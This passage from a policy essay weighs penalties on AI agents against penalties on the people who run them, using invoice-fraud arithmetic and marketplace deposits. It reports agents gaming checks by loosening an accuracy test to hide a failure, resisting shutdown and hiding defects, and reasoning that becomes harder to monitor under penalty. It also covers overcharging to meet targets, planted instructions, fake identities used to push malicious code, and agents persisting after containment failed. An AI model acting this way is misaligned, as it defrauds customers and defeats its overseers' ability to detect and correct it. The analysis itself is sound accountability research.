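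DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, makes a related argument from experience with scientific computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his example, an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation could make the run finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide the failure. A human scientist knows that doing this could end their career. The agent has no career, and a language model often keeps no memory from one call to the next, so it has nothing to lose from a future penalty.

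DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might develop a lasting interest in their own operation or reputation, and that penalties could then deter them. But he warns that such an agent might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep its authority, so penalties could turn "a delegation problem into an evasion problem". He thinks deterrence would work only if the authorities could impose sanctions reliably without giving the agent new reasons to escape control. In the false-invoice example, if an agent learned to hide its tracks and cut its chance of punishment from one in four to one in 20, the penalty would have to be five times as large to have the same deterrent effect.

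Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a study of AI incidents by two criminologists at Georgetown University, point to some evidence that this happens. In experiments where developers penalised models for what they wrote in their visible reasoning, that reasoning became less useful for monitoring the models. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to human offenders who respond to the risk of arrest by taking more care instead of stopping. The comparison is loose, because training changes the model itself, whereas the threat of a fine changes only the offender's incentives. Still, it is a reason to expect that penalties will make an agent harder to catch as well as better behaved.

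### Making the principal pay

A firm that runs a selling agent does care about money. Suppose its agent sends 1,000 invoices a month and overcharges by £100 on 20 of them because this helps it meet its sales target. The firm gains £2,000 a month. For £300 a month, it could buy software that compares each invoice with the delivery record and stops nine in ten of the false ones. Suppose also that buyers can prove the overcharge on a quarter of the false invoices that go out.

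| What the firm pays for each proven false invoice | Monthly result without the check | Monthly result with the check |
|---|---|---|
| £100, a refund | £1,500 gain | £150 loss |
| £400 | £0 | £300 loss |
| £500 | £500 loss | £350 loss |

If the firm only has to refund overcharges, it is better off without the check. Even when each proven invoice costs it £400, so that overcharging brings in nothing, the firm has no reason to buy the check. The check pays for itself only when that cost exceeds about £467. The firm then restrains its agent, which doesn't need to know about the penalty.

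This is the strongest reason to aim penalties at principals, but the threat has to change what happens before the agent acts. DeBardeleben argues that liability must lead to preventive controls and evidence for later review, or it will take effect only after the failure. He proposes that the system that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it. Light controls may be enough for read-only agents, but an agent that can pay suppliers needs much stronger ones.

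He also uses the attack on Hugging Face to explain why responsibility belongs with people. He thinks that saying the agents went rogue misplaces the blame, because after OpenAI's containment failed, they kept pursuing the objective it had given them.

The principal isn't always the only party at fault. If a planted instruction made the seller's agent send the false invoices, the seller was a victim too. The developer might have prevented this by training a more resistant model, or the marketplace by filtering out the instruction. Lemieux and Abouzeid divide the duty to prevent harm among developers, the partners who test models, the operators who run agents, and platforms, and keep this duty separate from blame and legal liability. A court still has to decide who pays. If the seller always pays, the developer has less reason to improve the model, and if the developer always pays, the seller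 has less reason to limit what its agent can do.

### Where outside penalties fail

Courts work only where both sides answer to them. If the mill is abroad and its government doesn't help, the bakery may win its case and never collect. Governments that threaten one another's AI projects have no court whose penalties they would all accept. An AI system that no human controls would be harder still to punish, because it would have no principal to fine. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), defence specialists linked to Los Alamos, warn that such a system would have different motives from human opponents and "might be impossible to deter or threaten".

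Software can replace some of the missing authority. A program can hold both sides' deposits and release them by a fixed rule, without a judge. This works if the goods are data or computing time, which the program can inspect. For physical goods such as flour, the program needs a delivery record that both sides trust, as escrow does.

Speed is also a problem. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions that the agents attacking it took over several days. A lawsuit takes months, by which time an attacker can have spent the money or closed the company. Marketplaces can suspend an account in seconds, but a fast decision is more likely to be wrong. If one complaint is enough for a suspension, a rival can invent one and get an honest mill suspended the week before Christmas. The marketplace could hold the disputed payment immediately and suspend the mill only after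 checking the delivery records. A false complaint would then only delay one payment by a few days.

Penalties also require someone to penalize. The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib reviewer came forward only anonymously, and anyone can run an openly available model without telling its developer. Agents can also create fake identities. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents did so in some cases to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could make deterrence fail.

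A marketplace can partly solve this by refusing agents whose principals haven't proved their identity, or by asking anonymous sellers for larger deposits. Neither helps much if the principal is a company with £50 in the bank and an owner nobody can trace. A £160 deposit won't deter a seller that expects to make £10,000 from a single order, and a deposit large enough to deter it would drive away many honest sellers. The bakery can keep its orders small or use escrow.

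Deposits, contracts and mediators cover only those who have agreed to them, such as sellers who have signed the marketplace's rules. An outsider that breaks into the bakery's order system has signed nothing and left no deposit, so only the police and the courts can penalize it, and they have to find it first.
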